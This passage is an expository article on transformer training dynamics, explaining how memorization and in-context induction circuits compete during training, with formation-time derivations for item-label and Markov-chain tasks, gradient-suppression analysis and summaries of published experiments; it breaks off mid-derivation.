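# Learning-speed races between memorization and induction circuits

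## Two ways to fit the same data, and what has to be explained

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, takes a sequence, such as the words of a text, and outputs a probability for each possible continuation. A correct prediction can draw on the network's weights, the prompt, or both. In-weights learning (IWL), or memorization, means answering from the weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which can hold an association that came up many times in the training data. In-context learning (ICL) means answering from the prompt, the sequence supplied at the moment of use, which may contain the answer or enough evidence to work it out. ICL does not change the weights.

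Some training sets can be fit either by memorizing or by learning in context, and the same architecture does one or the other depending on the conditions. Kinetic accounts attribute the difference to speed, because the solution that forms first removes the error that would have driven the other to form.

### Training, attention and the induction head

Training begins with random weights. The network processes a training sequence, and a formula called the loss scores its prediction. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. An even guess between two labels costs 0.69, while a correct answer held with 99% confidence costs 0.01. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight $\theta$, how much the loss $L$ would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves the weight a small step downhill:

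$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats for thousands or millions of steps, and $t$ will stand for the training time elapsed.

Each step of this procedure depends only on the slope at the current weights, so a better solution far away does not affect the path. The slope also flattens as the answers improve. With two possible labels, the error signal that reaches the rest of the network is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct label. The signal is therefore fifty times stronger at $p = 0.5$ than at $p = 0.99$, whichever part of the network produced the confident answer.

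A transformer represents each element of its input, called a token, as a list of numbers (a vector), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A layer usually has two blocks, each of which adds its output to the vector already there. The attention block moves information between positions. For the current token it computes a matching score $s_j$ with each token $j$ in its view, converts the scores into weights that sum to one,

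$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},$$

and adds up information from those tokens in these proportions. If one score far exceeds the rest, the block in effect copies from a single place. An attention head is one such unit, and a layer may have several. The feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time and has no access to the others. It can compute complicated functions of the vector it receives, which makes it a natural place to store a table of associations.

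*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how attention heads in two successive layers can combine into a circuit that completes repeated patterns. A previous-token head in the first layer records in each token's vector which token came just before it. A head in the second layer, the classic induction head, then compares the current token with these records, finds a position whose predecessor matches, and copies the token at that position. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the circuit matches "cat" with the record attached to "sat" and raises the probability of "sat". The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. The wider term "induction circuit" covers any attention mechanism that finds an earlier match to the current item and copies what went with it.

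### Two tasks

Researchers study the two strategies on artificial data, where they know exactly what there is to memorize. The first task used here, the item-label task, comes from *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024), which simplified an earlier design. Before training, Nguyen and Reddy generate $K$ items, which are random vectors, and give each one of two labels at random. These pairs stay fixed. A training prompt shows $N$ labelled items drawn from the set, then repeats one of them without its label as the query, and the network must supply the label. In their standard setting, $N$ is 100.

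With words standing in for the random vectors and $N = 4$, a prompt might be:

> fig +, oak −, elm +, ash −, oak ?

The in-context solution finds the earlier "oak" and copies the minus sign beside it. The in-weights solution does not use the first four entries. "Oak" has had a minus sign throughout training, so an MLP that has stored this fact needs only the query. Both solutions give the right answer on every training prompt.

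The number of steps the in-context solution needs depends on how the input is laid out. If each label is its own token, the circuit needs both steps, because the label's vector must first take in information about the item before it. Nguyen and Reddy join each item and its label into a single token, so one attention layer can match on the item part and copy the label part.

In the second task, the Markov-chain task, the network predicts a random process that moves among a few states. The probability of each next state depends only on the present one, and a table of these probabilities, the transition matrix, defines the chain. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version in which $K$ random chains stay fixed throughout training and each training sequence, of length $N$, comes from one of them.

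Suppose there are three states and the sequence so far is A B A C A B B A. The in-context solution counts what has followed the current state, A, which is B twice and C once. If we know only that the chains are random, the best estimate adds one to every count, giving B a probability of 3/6, C 2/6 and A 1/6. A two-layer network can nearly do this with a statistical induction head, as Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) call it in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. The second layer finds all earlier occurrences of the current state and averages over what followed.

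The memorizing solution infers which stored chain produced the sequence. Let $K = 2$, with both chains equally common and identical except in what follows A. The first moves from A to B with probability 0.8 and to C with probability 0.1, and the second reverses these probabilities. The three observed moves out of A are then eight times as likely under the first chain. Weighting the stored tables by 8/9 and 1/9 gives B a probability of about 0.72.

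In this setting, memorizing means storing the $K$ transition matrices in the weights. The network has few repeated sequences to learn by heart, because Park and colleagues draw fresh ones at every training step. It still uses the prompt to identify the right matrix. The strategy counts as in-weights learning because the predicted probabilities come from the stored matrices, and it fails on a chain outside the training set.

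### Telling the strategies apart

Since both strategies succeed on the training prompts of the item-label task, training accuracy cannot reveal which one a network uses. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, separated them with two kinds of test prompt, and later work has kept the idea. To test ICL, the experimenter uses new items and puts their labels in the prompt:

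> dax +, wug −, blick +, zop −, wug ?

Nothing in the weights links "wug" to a label, so only the prompt can help. To test IWL, the experimenter queries a training item and leaves its copy out of the prompt:

> fig +, elm +, ash −, yew −, oak ?

Now the prompt is useless and only a stored association can do better than chance. A network may pass both tests, or neither.

Chan and colleagues used images of handwritten characters from about 1,600 classes. In their ICL test, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two unfamiliar classes and compared the network's scores for only those two labels, so chance accuracy was one half. In the IWL test, any training label could be correct, so chance accuracy was about 1 in 1,600.

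A low score on the IWL test is weaker evidence against in-weights learning than it seems. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained networks only on prompts that contained a match for the query. The test prompts had no match, so they were unlike anything in training, and IWL accuracy rose very slowly even though accuracy on training prompts was 100%.

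For Markov chains, the ICL test is a sequence from a newly drawn chain. Gibson and colleagues also compare the network's output with four ideal predictors. Two are given the $K$ training chains and two are not. In each group, one predictor uses only the frequencies of single states and the other uses the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of states. A training loss below what the best counting predictor can achieve is also a sign of memorization, because the network must have stored something about the particular chains.

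### What experiments have found

Whether a network memorizes or generalizes depends sharply on $K$. Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, made many classification tasks from one set of digit images by scrambling the pixels and permuting the labels. Their transformer needed at least 8,192 such tasks before it could learn an unfamiliar one from examples in the prompt. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a similar boundary between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks in linear regression, where each task is a hidden rule relating inputs to a numerical output. Training on more sequences per task moved the network closer to the memorizing solution just below the boundary and further toward the general one above it. For the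 item-label task, Nguyen and Reddy put the diversity threshold, $K^*$, near 10,000 in their standard setting. The effect also appears in models simple enough to analyze exactly. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on test data rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100.

In-context learning also arrives suddenly. Kirsch and colleagues saw the loss plateau for about 35,000 steps and then drop. Olsson and colleagues found that language models with more than one layer acquired most of their in-context learning ability in a short period early in training, as induction heads formed.

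Near the threshold, runs that differ only in their random seed split into two groups. Kirsch and colleagues repeated training with 32 seeds at each of several task counts. Around 6,000 tasks, almost every run had either memorized or generalized.

The statistics of the data matter as well as the number of items. Chan and colleagues got more in-context learning from bursty data, in which an item tends to occur several times within one sequence, and from data with many rarely seen classes.

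In-context learning can fade if training goes on long enough. Singh and colleagues saw it emerge and then give way to memorization while the training loss was still falling. Chan and colleagues had used the same setting but stopped training before in-context learning peaked.

### The puzzle and two proposed answers

These findings are strange because, in the Markov-chain task, generalizing reduces the training loss less effectively than memorizing. Picking one chain out of 64 takes six bits of evidence, which a short stretch of sequence can supply, whereas counting has to estimate a whole transition matrix. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) gives the comparison exactly for a simpler task in which each document draws its words independently from one of $K$ fixed topics. The memorizing predictor needs a context of the order of $\log K$ words to recognize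 the topic, and its remaining uncertainty then shrinks exponentially. After $n$ words from a vocabulary of size $V$, the counting predictor still has an excess loss of about $(V-1)/2n$ on a new topic. The paper also notes that, with unlimited data and training time, a sufficiently expressive and well-optimized learner must end up memorizing. Yet above the threshold, the regression networks of Raventós and colleagues moved toward the general solution despite its higher training loss.

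The puzzle is milder in the item-label task. Nguyen and Reddy observe that perfect memorization minimizes the loss on a finite training set, but when every prompt contains the answer, a sharp enough copying circuit also drives the loss toward zero. The two solutions then tie, so the loss can't explain why the outcome would depend on $K$.

On the capacity account, a network generalizes beyond some $K$ because it has no room to memorize. A chain with ten states has 90 free transition probabilities, so memorizing $K$ chains requires storing $90K$ numbers, and a network of fixed size must eventually run out of room. The in-context circuit takes the same space whatever $K$ is. Kirsch and colleagues gave an early version of this explanation, noting that more tasks are harder to memorize with a fixed capacity. They had also found that a plain feed-forward classifier, which sees one image at a time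 and so has no context to learn from, could fit a number of tasks proportional to its size. On this view, the memorizing solution would have the lowest loss, but the network cannot represent it once $K$ passes $K^*$, the point where storage runs out.

The kinetic account allows that the network may have ample room. What counts is how long each solution takes to form. Let $t_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ be the formation time of the induction circuit and $t_{\mathrm{mem}}(K)$ the time the network needs to memorize $K$ items. The circuit implements a single rule, so in the simplest version of the account its formation time does not depend on $K$ when memorization is too slow to interfere. Memorization time grows with $K$, because each item turns up less often and there are more of them to store. If memorization finishes first, the answers are already right, the factor $1-p$ is close to zero, and the induction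 circuit receives almost no signal from which to form. This weakening of one circuit's learning signal by another's success is gradient suppression. If the circuit forms first, it suppresses memorization in the same way. The network therefore learns in context when

$$t_{\mathrm{ICL}} < t_{\mathrm{mem}}(K),$$

and $K^*$ is the value of $K$ at which the two times are equal. The lower loss of the memorizing solution, where it has one, does not affect the outcome at this stage, since gradient descent follows the local slope and never compares the two end points.

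Nguyen and Reddy treat the capacity account as the case in which $t_{\mathrm{mem}}(K)$ is infinite. The network can never finish memorizing, so some error always remains and the induction circuit eventually forms. Both accounts are compatible with a higher threshold in larger networks, since a larger network may store more and may also memorize faster. An experiment that slows the induction circuit without changing the architecture could distinguish them, because $K^*$ should stay the same if storage sets the boundary but rise if speed does.

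## How long an induction circuit takes to form

The formation time $t_{\mathrm{ICL}}$ is easier to study than the memorization time, because an experimenter can rule out memorization by using new items in every training prompt. The whole delay then comes from the induction circuit. This delay can be long even though the rule is simple. Accuracy stays near chance and then jumps, and the jump can come at very different times in runs that differ only in their random seed.

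### A one-layer model

Nguyen and Reddy explain this behaviour with a simplified version of their one-layer transformer for the item-label task. Two numbers replace the weight matrices of the attention head. The match strength $\beta$ sets how strongly the query attends to items that resemble it, and the copy strength $w$ sets how much those items' labels count towards the answer. Any memorizing happens in an MLP that receives only the query item. The attention head and the MLP each produce a score, positive for a plus label and negative for a minus, and the network adds the two scores to get $z$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns $z$ into the probability of a plus.

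The attention head's score is

$$z_{\mathrm{ATT}} = w\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\ell_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j\cdot x_q}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta\, x_k\cdot x_q}},$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th item in the prompt, $\ell_j = \pm 1$ is its label and $x_q$ is the query. The items are long random vectors, so the product $x_j \cdot x_q$ is close to 1 for the query's own copy and close to 0 for everything else. The copy therefore receives a share of the attention equal to

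$$a_{\mathrm{copy}} = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+N-1}.$$

With $N = 100$ and $\beta = 0$, this is 1%, the same as for any other item. It reaches one half only when $\beta$ is about 4.6. A working circuit needs both $\beta$ and $w$ to be well above 1, and training starts with both near zero.

The reduction assumes that the attention head and the MLP contribute independently to the answer, and that two numbers capture what matters about the head. Nguyen and Reddy do not derive either assumption from the full transformer. They show that the reduced model reproduces the sudden onset and the sharp dependence on $K$, and then test its predictions on the full transformer.

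### The loss near the start

Let $\varphi$ be the MLP's score in favour of the correct label. While $w$ and $\beta$ are small, the average loss is approximately

$$L \approx \big\langle \log(1+e^{-\varphi})\big\rangle - \frac{c_1}{N}\Bigl(w\,e^{\beta} - \tfrac12\,c_2\,w^2\Bigr),$$

where the angle brackets average over the training items and

$$c_1 = \langle \sigma(-\varphi)\rangle, \qquad c_2 = 1 - \frac{\langle \sigma(-\varphi)^2\rangle}{c_1}.$$

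The first term is the loss of the MLP on its own. The coefficient $c_1$ is the probability that the MLP still assigns to the wrong label, averaged over the training set. This probability is the factor $1-p$ in the error signal. For an untrained MLP, $\varphi$ is near zero and both $c_1$ and $c_2$ are one half. Memorization lowers $c_1$, and therefore how much the attention head can reduce the loss, but for now we hold $c_1$ at one half.

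We can split the gain $w\,e^{\beta}$ into two parts by writing $e^{\beta}$ as $(e^{\beta}-1)+1$. The part $e^{\beta}-1$ is the extra attention that the copy receives compared with an ordinary item. The remaining 1 does not depend on matching. The query repeats one of the $N$ items in the prompt, so if 55 of 100 items have a plus, the query has a plus with probability 0.55. A head that averages all the labels can use this to predict the query's label. The term with $c_2$ is the penalty for doing so, since the label count is a noisy guide and a large $w$ amplifies the noise.

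Gradient descent on this loss moves the two strengths at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,\bigl(e^{\beta}-c_2\,w\bigr), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

Time $t$ is proportional to the number of training steps, with a constant that the theory leaves open.

Suppose $w$ and $\beta$ both start at zero. At first $\beta$ does not move, because better matching does not help while the head passes no labels on. But averaging the labels helps slightly, so $w$ grows at a speed of $c_1/N$, or 0.005 per unit of time when $N = 100$. Once $w$ is positive, $\beta$ starts to grow too, and a larger $\beta$ speeds up the growth of both through the factor $e^{\beta}$. Because this growth reinforces itself, the circuit seems to form suddenly, even though the process began at the first step.

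### The formation time

Early on, $c_2 w$ is small compared with $e^{\beta}$, and Nguyen and Reddy drop it. Dividing one equation by the other then gives $dw/d\beta = 1/w$. If $w$ starts at zero and $\beta$ at $\beta_0$, it follows that $w = \sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}$, and the equation for $\beta$ becomes

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{c_1}{N}\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}\;e^{\beta}.$$

The formation time is the time $\beta$ needs to run from $\beta_0$ to a very large value. With $c_1 = 1/2$,

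$$t_{\mathrm{ICL}} \approx 2N\int_{\beta_0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-\beta}}{\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}}\,d\beta = N\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{-\beta_0}.$$

Taking the upper limit to infinity changes the estimate little, because the last part of the range takes almost no time. Dropping $c_2 w$ makes the estimate slightly too short.

For $N = 100$, the formula gives about 251 time units if $\beta_0 = 0$, 152 if $\beta_0 = 0.5$, and 413 if $\beta_0 = -0.5$.

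By the same integral, the run that starts at $\beta_0 = 0$ takes half its formation time to reach $\beta = 0.23$, where the copy's share of the attention has risen from 1% to 1.25%. After nine tenths of the time, the share is still below 4%. Nearly all of the visible change happens in the last tenth, although increasing $\beta$ lowers the loss throughout.

Onset times vary so much because the starting value $\beta_0$ appears in an exponent. Random initialization spreads $\beta_0$ roughly symmetrically around its mean, but the exponent makes the spread of onset times lopsided. Starting half a unit above zero shortens the time by 99 units, while starting half a unit below lengthens it by 162. Starting a full unit below raises the total to about 681. The distribution of formation times therefore has a long tail, with most runs forming the circuit fairly early and a few taking much longer.

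When $\beta_0$ is strongly negative, the circuit takes even longer to form. The copy strength quickly rises to $w = e^{\beta}/c_2$, a very small value at which the benefit of averaging labels balances the noise, and stalls there. The match strength then grows slowly, and the formation time becomes proportional to $Ne^{-2\beta_0}$.

Nguyen and Reddy tested the formula on the full one-layer transformer, with its ordinary weight matrices. They drew a new set of items at every training step to make memorization impossible, and recorded when accuracy on the in-context test passed 95%. With about 100 seeds for each value of $N$, the median formation time grew linearly with $N$, and the histograms had the predicted long tails. A two-layer transformer, with at least 29 seeds for each $N$, showed the same linear growth and broadly similar tails.

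Linear growth alone would be weak support for these particular equations. The copy is one of $N$ tokens and at first gets $1/N$ of the attention, so almost any theory in which this dilution weakens the gradient would predict linear growth. The long tail is stronger evidence because it depends on the exponential. The theory should also fail once $N$ is large enough, since random vectors of finite length (63 components in these experiments) are not exactly orthogonal, and their many small overlaps will add up. Nguyen and Reddy do not work out how large $N$ must be for this to happen.

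### What happens when the labels balance

A sharper test follows from the odd "+1" in the gain term, the part that comes from averaging labels. Suppose that every prompt contains exactly $N/2$ plus labels and $N/2$ minus labels. Averaging is now worthless, and the loss becomes

$$L' \approx \big\langle \log(1+e^{-\varphi})\big\rangle - \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,(e^{\beta}-1).$$

The loss has zero slope in both directions at $w = \beta = 0$, and this starting point is now a saddle point, from which the loss falls along some paths and rises along others. Close to it, $dw/dt \approx (c_1/N)\beta$ and $d\beta/dt \approx (c_1/N)w$, so each strength grows only if the other already has the right sign. The sum $w+\beta$ grows while the difference shrinks, and the sign of the sum at initialization determines which direction the network moves.

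If the sum is positive, the network ends up with the copying circuit. If it is negative, both strengths become negative, so the query attends to everything except its own copy and the head reverses the labels it finds. This still points to the correct answer. When the copy has a plus, the other 99 items contain 49 pluses and 50 minuses, so reversing their majority gives the correct plus. But the minuses outnumber the pluses by only one, so the evidence is tiny. Gradient descent stays at this poor solution because no small change to the strengths improves it.

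Nguyen and Reddy trained the full one-layer transformer on such balanced prompts, with $N = 100$ and about 20 seeds for each $K$. They counted a run as successful if its final in-context accuracy exceeded 75%. Far fewer runs succeeded than on the standard data. With 31,336 items, about three times the usual threshold, many runs never learned in context, and some levelled off at intermediate accuracies that the standard task does not produce.

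This is good evidence that the path training takes matters. Balancing the labels leaves the copying rule just as accurate and adds no items to memorize, so an explanation based only on which solutions the network can represent, and how low their loss is, gives no obvious reason to expect a difference. Balancing removes only the crude strategy of averaging the labels, which the finished circuit does not need but which starts its formation.

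### Several parts that must come together

Earlier work found that the classic two-layer induction head similarly depends on a crude first step. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a two-layer attention network with a classifier on top. Items and labels were separate tokens, and a typical prompt contained eight of each, with the labels drawn from a set of 32. Before its accuracy jumped, the network slowly learned to guess one of the labels in the prompt, which raised accuracy from about 1/32 towards 1/8. During that phase the first layer still spread its attention evenly. Attention from each label to the item before it and from the query to the correct label appeared together, and only at the jump.

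Reddy reduced the induction head to two parameters, one for attention to the previous token and one for matching, and kept a trainable classifier. The reduced model reproduced the jump and the effects of the data on the balance between in-context and in-weights learning. A simplified formula for the loss suggested why the jump is so steep. The previous-token strength is nested inside the matching score, which is nested inside the classifier's score, and each passes through an exponential. The classifier improves first, gradually, until the loss reaches a cliff where the two attention strengths grow rapidly.

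Reddy tested whether the slow phase was necessary by removing it. With only eight labels, each prompt contained every label exactly once, so guessing among the labels in the prompt gave no advantage. Only two of six seeds then learned in context, while the other four moved slowly towards a poor solution. In the formula, the classifier's initial slope is proportional to the number of labels missing from the prompt. When none is missing, training starts at a saddle point, much as it does with Nguyen and Reddy's balanced prompts.

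Reddy inferred the order of events mainly by watching quantities change during training, whereas Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened in the training itself in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. Their two-layer attention network was given two labelled images and a query image that matched one of them. Any image could come with any of five labels, so memorizing image-label pairs didn't help. Accuracy plateaued at 50%, while the network picked between the two labels shown, and then rose to 99.99%.

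In a method they call clamping, the researchers held chosen activations at their ideal values from the first training step and let the remaining parts learn. If the loss drops suddenly because several parts depend on one another to learn, supplying all but one should make the loss fall smoothly.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
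| Previous-token attention pattern | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| Complete first-layer operation | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, drop of about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three sub-circuits have to form: one in the first layer that records the previous token, one in the second layer that finds the match, and one that copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the match and treated copying as easy.

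A model that learns a product of three vectors illustrates how the parts of an induction circuit interact during training. The same effect appears if each vector is replaced with a single number, so that the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. The slope that drives $a$ upward is then $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the slope is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ already have their final value of 1, it is 0.9, ninety times as large. All three parts therefore learn slowly when they start together, but each learns quickly once the others are in place.

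The study also found that induction heads formed later when there were more image classes, even though there was nothing to memorize. This qualifies the simplest kinetic account, which assumes that formation time does not depend on $K$. Clamping experiments showed that the delay came from the matching step, plausibly because a larger set of images contains more pairs that look alike, so the match has to be more precise. Adding labels delayed copying but did not affect matching. Long random vectors resemble one another very little, however many there are, which may be why Nguyen and Reddy can leave this effect out of their theory. The assumption that formation time is independent of $K$ should be safest when a single matching rule separates the items equally well at any $K$.

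Although one second-layer head was enough to solve the task almost perfectly, a network with all eight heads available solved it sooner than one restricted to a single head. Extra capacity can therefore change the outcome of a race by changing how fast a circuit forms, even when the network doesn't need that capacity to represent the solution.

### Two weak biases in the Markov-chain task

If each part of an induction circuit is useless without the others, something still has to start its growth. Gibson and colleagues identify what does this for the statistical induction head in the limit of unlimited chains, where memorization cannot interfere.

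The analysis uses a symmetry of the task. All ten states are statistically interchangeable in the ensemble of random chains, so the weights for different states have to change in the same way, and single numbers can replace whole matrices. The resulting symmetry-constrained transformer has two attention layers and no MLP. Its prediction is a weighted mixture of four simple ones: a repeat of the current state, the first layer's average over the sequence, the second layer's average, and the second layer's average of the first layer's averages. Apart from the mixing weights, training changes only two numbers appreciably.

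The previous-state parameter $\delta$ controls the first layer. At position $i$, the preceding state receives the share

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+i-1}$$

of the attention. The matching parameter $\beta$ controls the second layer. A position scores highly there if the first layer, looking back from that position, has picked up a lot of the current state. When both parameters are large, the first layer records exactly the predecessor, the second attends only to positions whose predecessor was the current state, and the network reads off what followed.

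When both are zero, the two layers average over everything earlier in the sequence. Gradient descent soon stops the model from predicting a repeat of the current state. The model then predicts each state according to how often it has occurred, and the loss plateaus.

Networks don't go the wrong way from the start, although a rough calculation implies that they sometimes should. The calculation replaces sums over the sequence with their long-run averages, which makes the first useful term in the loss proportional to the product $\beta\delta$. The start would then be a saddle point. Gibson and colleagues show that this calculation leaves out two small correlations, one for each parameter.

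The bias on $\delta$ comes from the last few states. In an average random chain, the next state is slightly more likely than chance to match the state before the current one. For ten states, the probabilities of returning in two steps add up to about 1.08 on average, compared with 1 if there were no such tendency. Giving the previous state some extra weight therefore improves the prediction slightly, through the first layer's average, a route the finished circuit does not use.

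The bias on $\beta$ is less direct. Suppose the current state is A, and B often follows A. Wherever B occurred earlier, an A probably stood just before it. The first layer still averages over everything up to that point, so at position $i$ this single A adds only about $1/i$ to the average. Even so, A is slightly over-represented at the places where B occurred, and attending to places with an excess of A favours the right answer. The small contributions add up over the sequence to the harmonic number

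$$H_N = 1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1N \approx \log N + 0.58.$$

Near the plateau the two parameters therefore grow at the rates

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F_1}{3N}.$$

Here $F_1 \approx 0.08$ is the excess return probability, $I$ is a positive number that depends on the ensemble of chains, and each factor of one third is the weight of one surviving prediction in the mixture. Both parameters drift upward at a steady, slow pace. Once they are of order one, the exponentials in the attention weights take over, and the loss falls off a cliff to the value of the full counting solution. Because $\beta$ grows faster, it largely sets the waiting time, and

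$$t_{\mathrm{ICL}}\propto\frac{N}{\log N}.$$

This formula is for a network that predicts only the state after a full sequence of $N$. In autoregressive training, the usual kind for language models, the network predicts the next state after every prefix, and the loss averages over all of them. Short prefixes have a stronger bias, since $H_n/n$ is larger for small $n$. Averaging over prefixes changes the law to

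$$t_{\mathrm{ICL}}\propto\frac{2N}{(\log N)^2}.$$

Lengthening the sequence from 256 to 1,024 would multiply the formation time by 4 under a linear law, by 3.2 under $N/\log N$, and by about 2.6 under the autoregressive law. These differences are modest, so a scaling plot alone is a fairly weak test of which law holds.

Gibson and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by changing the data. After generating each sequence, they redrew its second-to-last state, which removes the correlation behind $F_1$ but leaves the longer-range statistics intact. $\delta$ can then grow only through its coupling to $\beta$, so $d\delta/dt$ is proportional to $\beta$. Since $\beta$ grows in proportion to $t$, $\delta$ should grow as $t^2$ instead of $t$. In the symmetry-constrained network, $\beta$ still grew linearly and $\delta$ grew as $t^2$, as predicted. A theory that had the wrong source for the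 drift would probably not have predicted this change.

### Why the laws differ, and where they fail

The linear law and the $N/\log N$ law are compatible because they describe different tasks. An item-label prompt contains one match for the query, which is clear from the start because the item and its label share a token. A single match among $N$ tokens gives a signal of order $1/N$. In the Markov-chain task, many positions follow an earlier occurrence of the current state, but each carries only a weak signal of it, of order $1/i$ at position $i$. Averaging these signals over the $N$ positions gives $(\log N)/N$. The number of layers does not by itself explain the difference, because Nguyen and Reddy found linear growth with two layers as well.

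*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives a third law, in which the formation time in a two-layer model grows as $N^2$. Items and labels are separate tokens, each a fresh random vector. All weights start at zero, and the loss is the squared error. The researchers prove that under these conditions training stays within 19 dimensions of the parameter space, whatever the size of the model. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions grew appreciably: attention from a label to its item, the match between the query and that item, and the output of the label found. Training only these three gave almost the same loss curve, though the loss fell slightly sooner. The researchers also prove that the three emerge in a fixed order when only they are trained.

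The quadratic law is loosely consistent with the comparison above. Only one item in the context again matches the query, but the first layer must now learn to connect label and item, so the signal from that match also starts out weak. Two dilutions of the signal, each of order $1/N$, would suggest a formation time that scales as $N^2$. This is a heuristic argument, not the paper's proof, but it shows why we should not expect a universal exponent. In all three results, longer contexts slow the circuit's formation, and the kinetic account requires at least this effect for $N$ to move the boundary between memorizing and generalizing.

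Whether these laws hold depends on how the network is trained. Gibson and colleagues tested them in a less constrained two-layer network, with learned embeddings, separate query, key and value matrices, and an MLP to produce the output. Both laws held with plain stochastic gradient descent and a position encoding that adds a learned bias to each attention score. They then switched to AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so a uniformly weak gradient no longer means slow learning. In autoregressive training, the formation time became almost independent of $N$. When the network predicted only after the full sequence, some dependence on $N$ remained, which they attribute to sampling noise from small batches.

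The predicted scaling failed completely with rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on position. This encoding mixes position with content in the same matching score, whereas the theory gives them separate parameters. Large initial weights made $\beta$ grow faster, though still linearly, and added a quadratic term to the growth of $\delta$ even on unaltered data. With small initial weights, neither parameter followed the simple growth laws.

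These exceptions are common. The main transformer that Gibson and colleagues use to map memorization and generalization has rotary encoding and is trained with AdamW, so the $N/\log N$ law does not apply to it, even though the law was meant to explain its behaviour. The slow start and the abrupt drop still occur, and above the diversity threshold the onset time still hardly depends on $K$. The formation time for such a network has to be measured, but the theory explains why there is a delay before the circuit forms.

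## How progress in one circuit slows the other

The formation times above hold only if the network cannot memorize. When the same items recur, the MLP learns their labels while the attention head's weights are still close to their initial values, and the induction circuit forms later or not at all. This happens even in Nguyen and Reddy's reduced model, where a single loss trains both parts but they share no weights and neither receives the other's output.

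### One error signal for both circuits

As before, let $\varphi$ be the MLP's score in favour of the correct label, and let $a$ be the attention head's. The network adds the two, so its loss on a prompt is $\log(1+e^{-(\varphi+a)})$. Take one weight $\theta$ in the MLP and one weight $\psi$ in the attention head. Gradient descent moves them in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta} = (1-p)\,\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial\theta},\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial\psi} = (1-p)\,\frac{\partial a}{\partial\psi},\qquad 1-p = \sigma(-\varphi-a).$$

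The derivative on the right of each expression depends only on the circuit that contains the weight. Both expressions share the factor $1-p$, which depends on the sum of the scores. If the MLP reaches a score of 3 for some item, $p$ rises to 0.95, and the signal from that item to every weight in the attention head falls from 0.5 to 0.05, even though the head has learned nothing.

The effect also occurs in networks other than transformers. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named it gradient starvation, after finding that features common in the training data weaken the gradient for rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units trained to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line can separate the classes, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When the points are shifted slightly so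 that a straight line can separate them, the network uses only the horizontal coordinate, even with longer training or a different optimizer. Lack of capacity can't be the reason, because the same network learned the curved boundary before the shift.

### Memorization slows the induction circuit

In the equations for the attention head, suppression enters through $c_1$, the MLP's average probability for the wrong label, which multiplies both growth rates. Memorization therefore works like a brake on the circuit's clock. Once $c_1$ is free to change, the circuit forms when

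$$2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt' = N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}.$$

For $N = 100$ and $\beta_0 = 0$, the right-hand side is about 251. If $c_1$ stays at 0.5 for 100 units of time and then drops to 0.05, the integral grows a tenth as fast after the drop, and the remaining 151 takes another 1,510 units of time. If $c_1$ keeps falling quickly enough, the integral never reaches 251 and the circuit never forms.

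Since $c_1$ is an average, partial memorization slows the circuit's formation but doesn't stop it. If an MLP has perfectly learned half the items and nothing about the other half, $c_1$ is 0.25 and the circuit still forms at half speed.

### The induction circuit slows memorization only after it has formed

Memorization slows the induction circuit from early on, but the induction circuit has little effect on memorization until its own sudden onset. In the example with $N = 100$, at nine tenths of its formation time, the attention head adds on average only about 0.06 to the score of the correct label. This reduces the MLP's error signal on an unlearned item from 0.5 to about 0.485. Until the onset, the MLP therefore memorizes almost as fast as it would without the attention head, so an experimenter can measure the speed of memorization on an MLP trained alone.

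The situation reverses once the circuit has formed. The copy then receives nearly all the attention and the head's score is close to $w$, so the loss becomes

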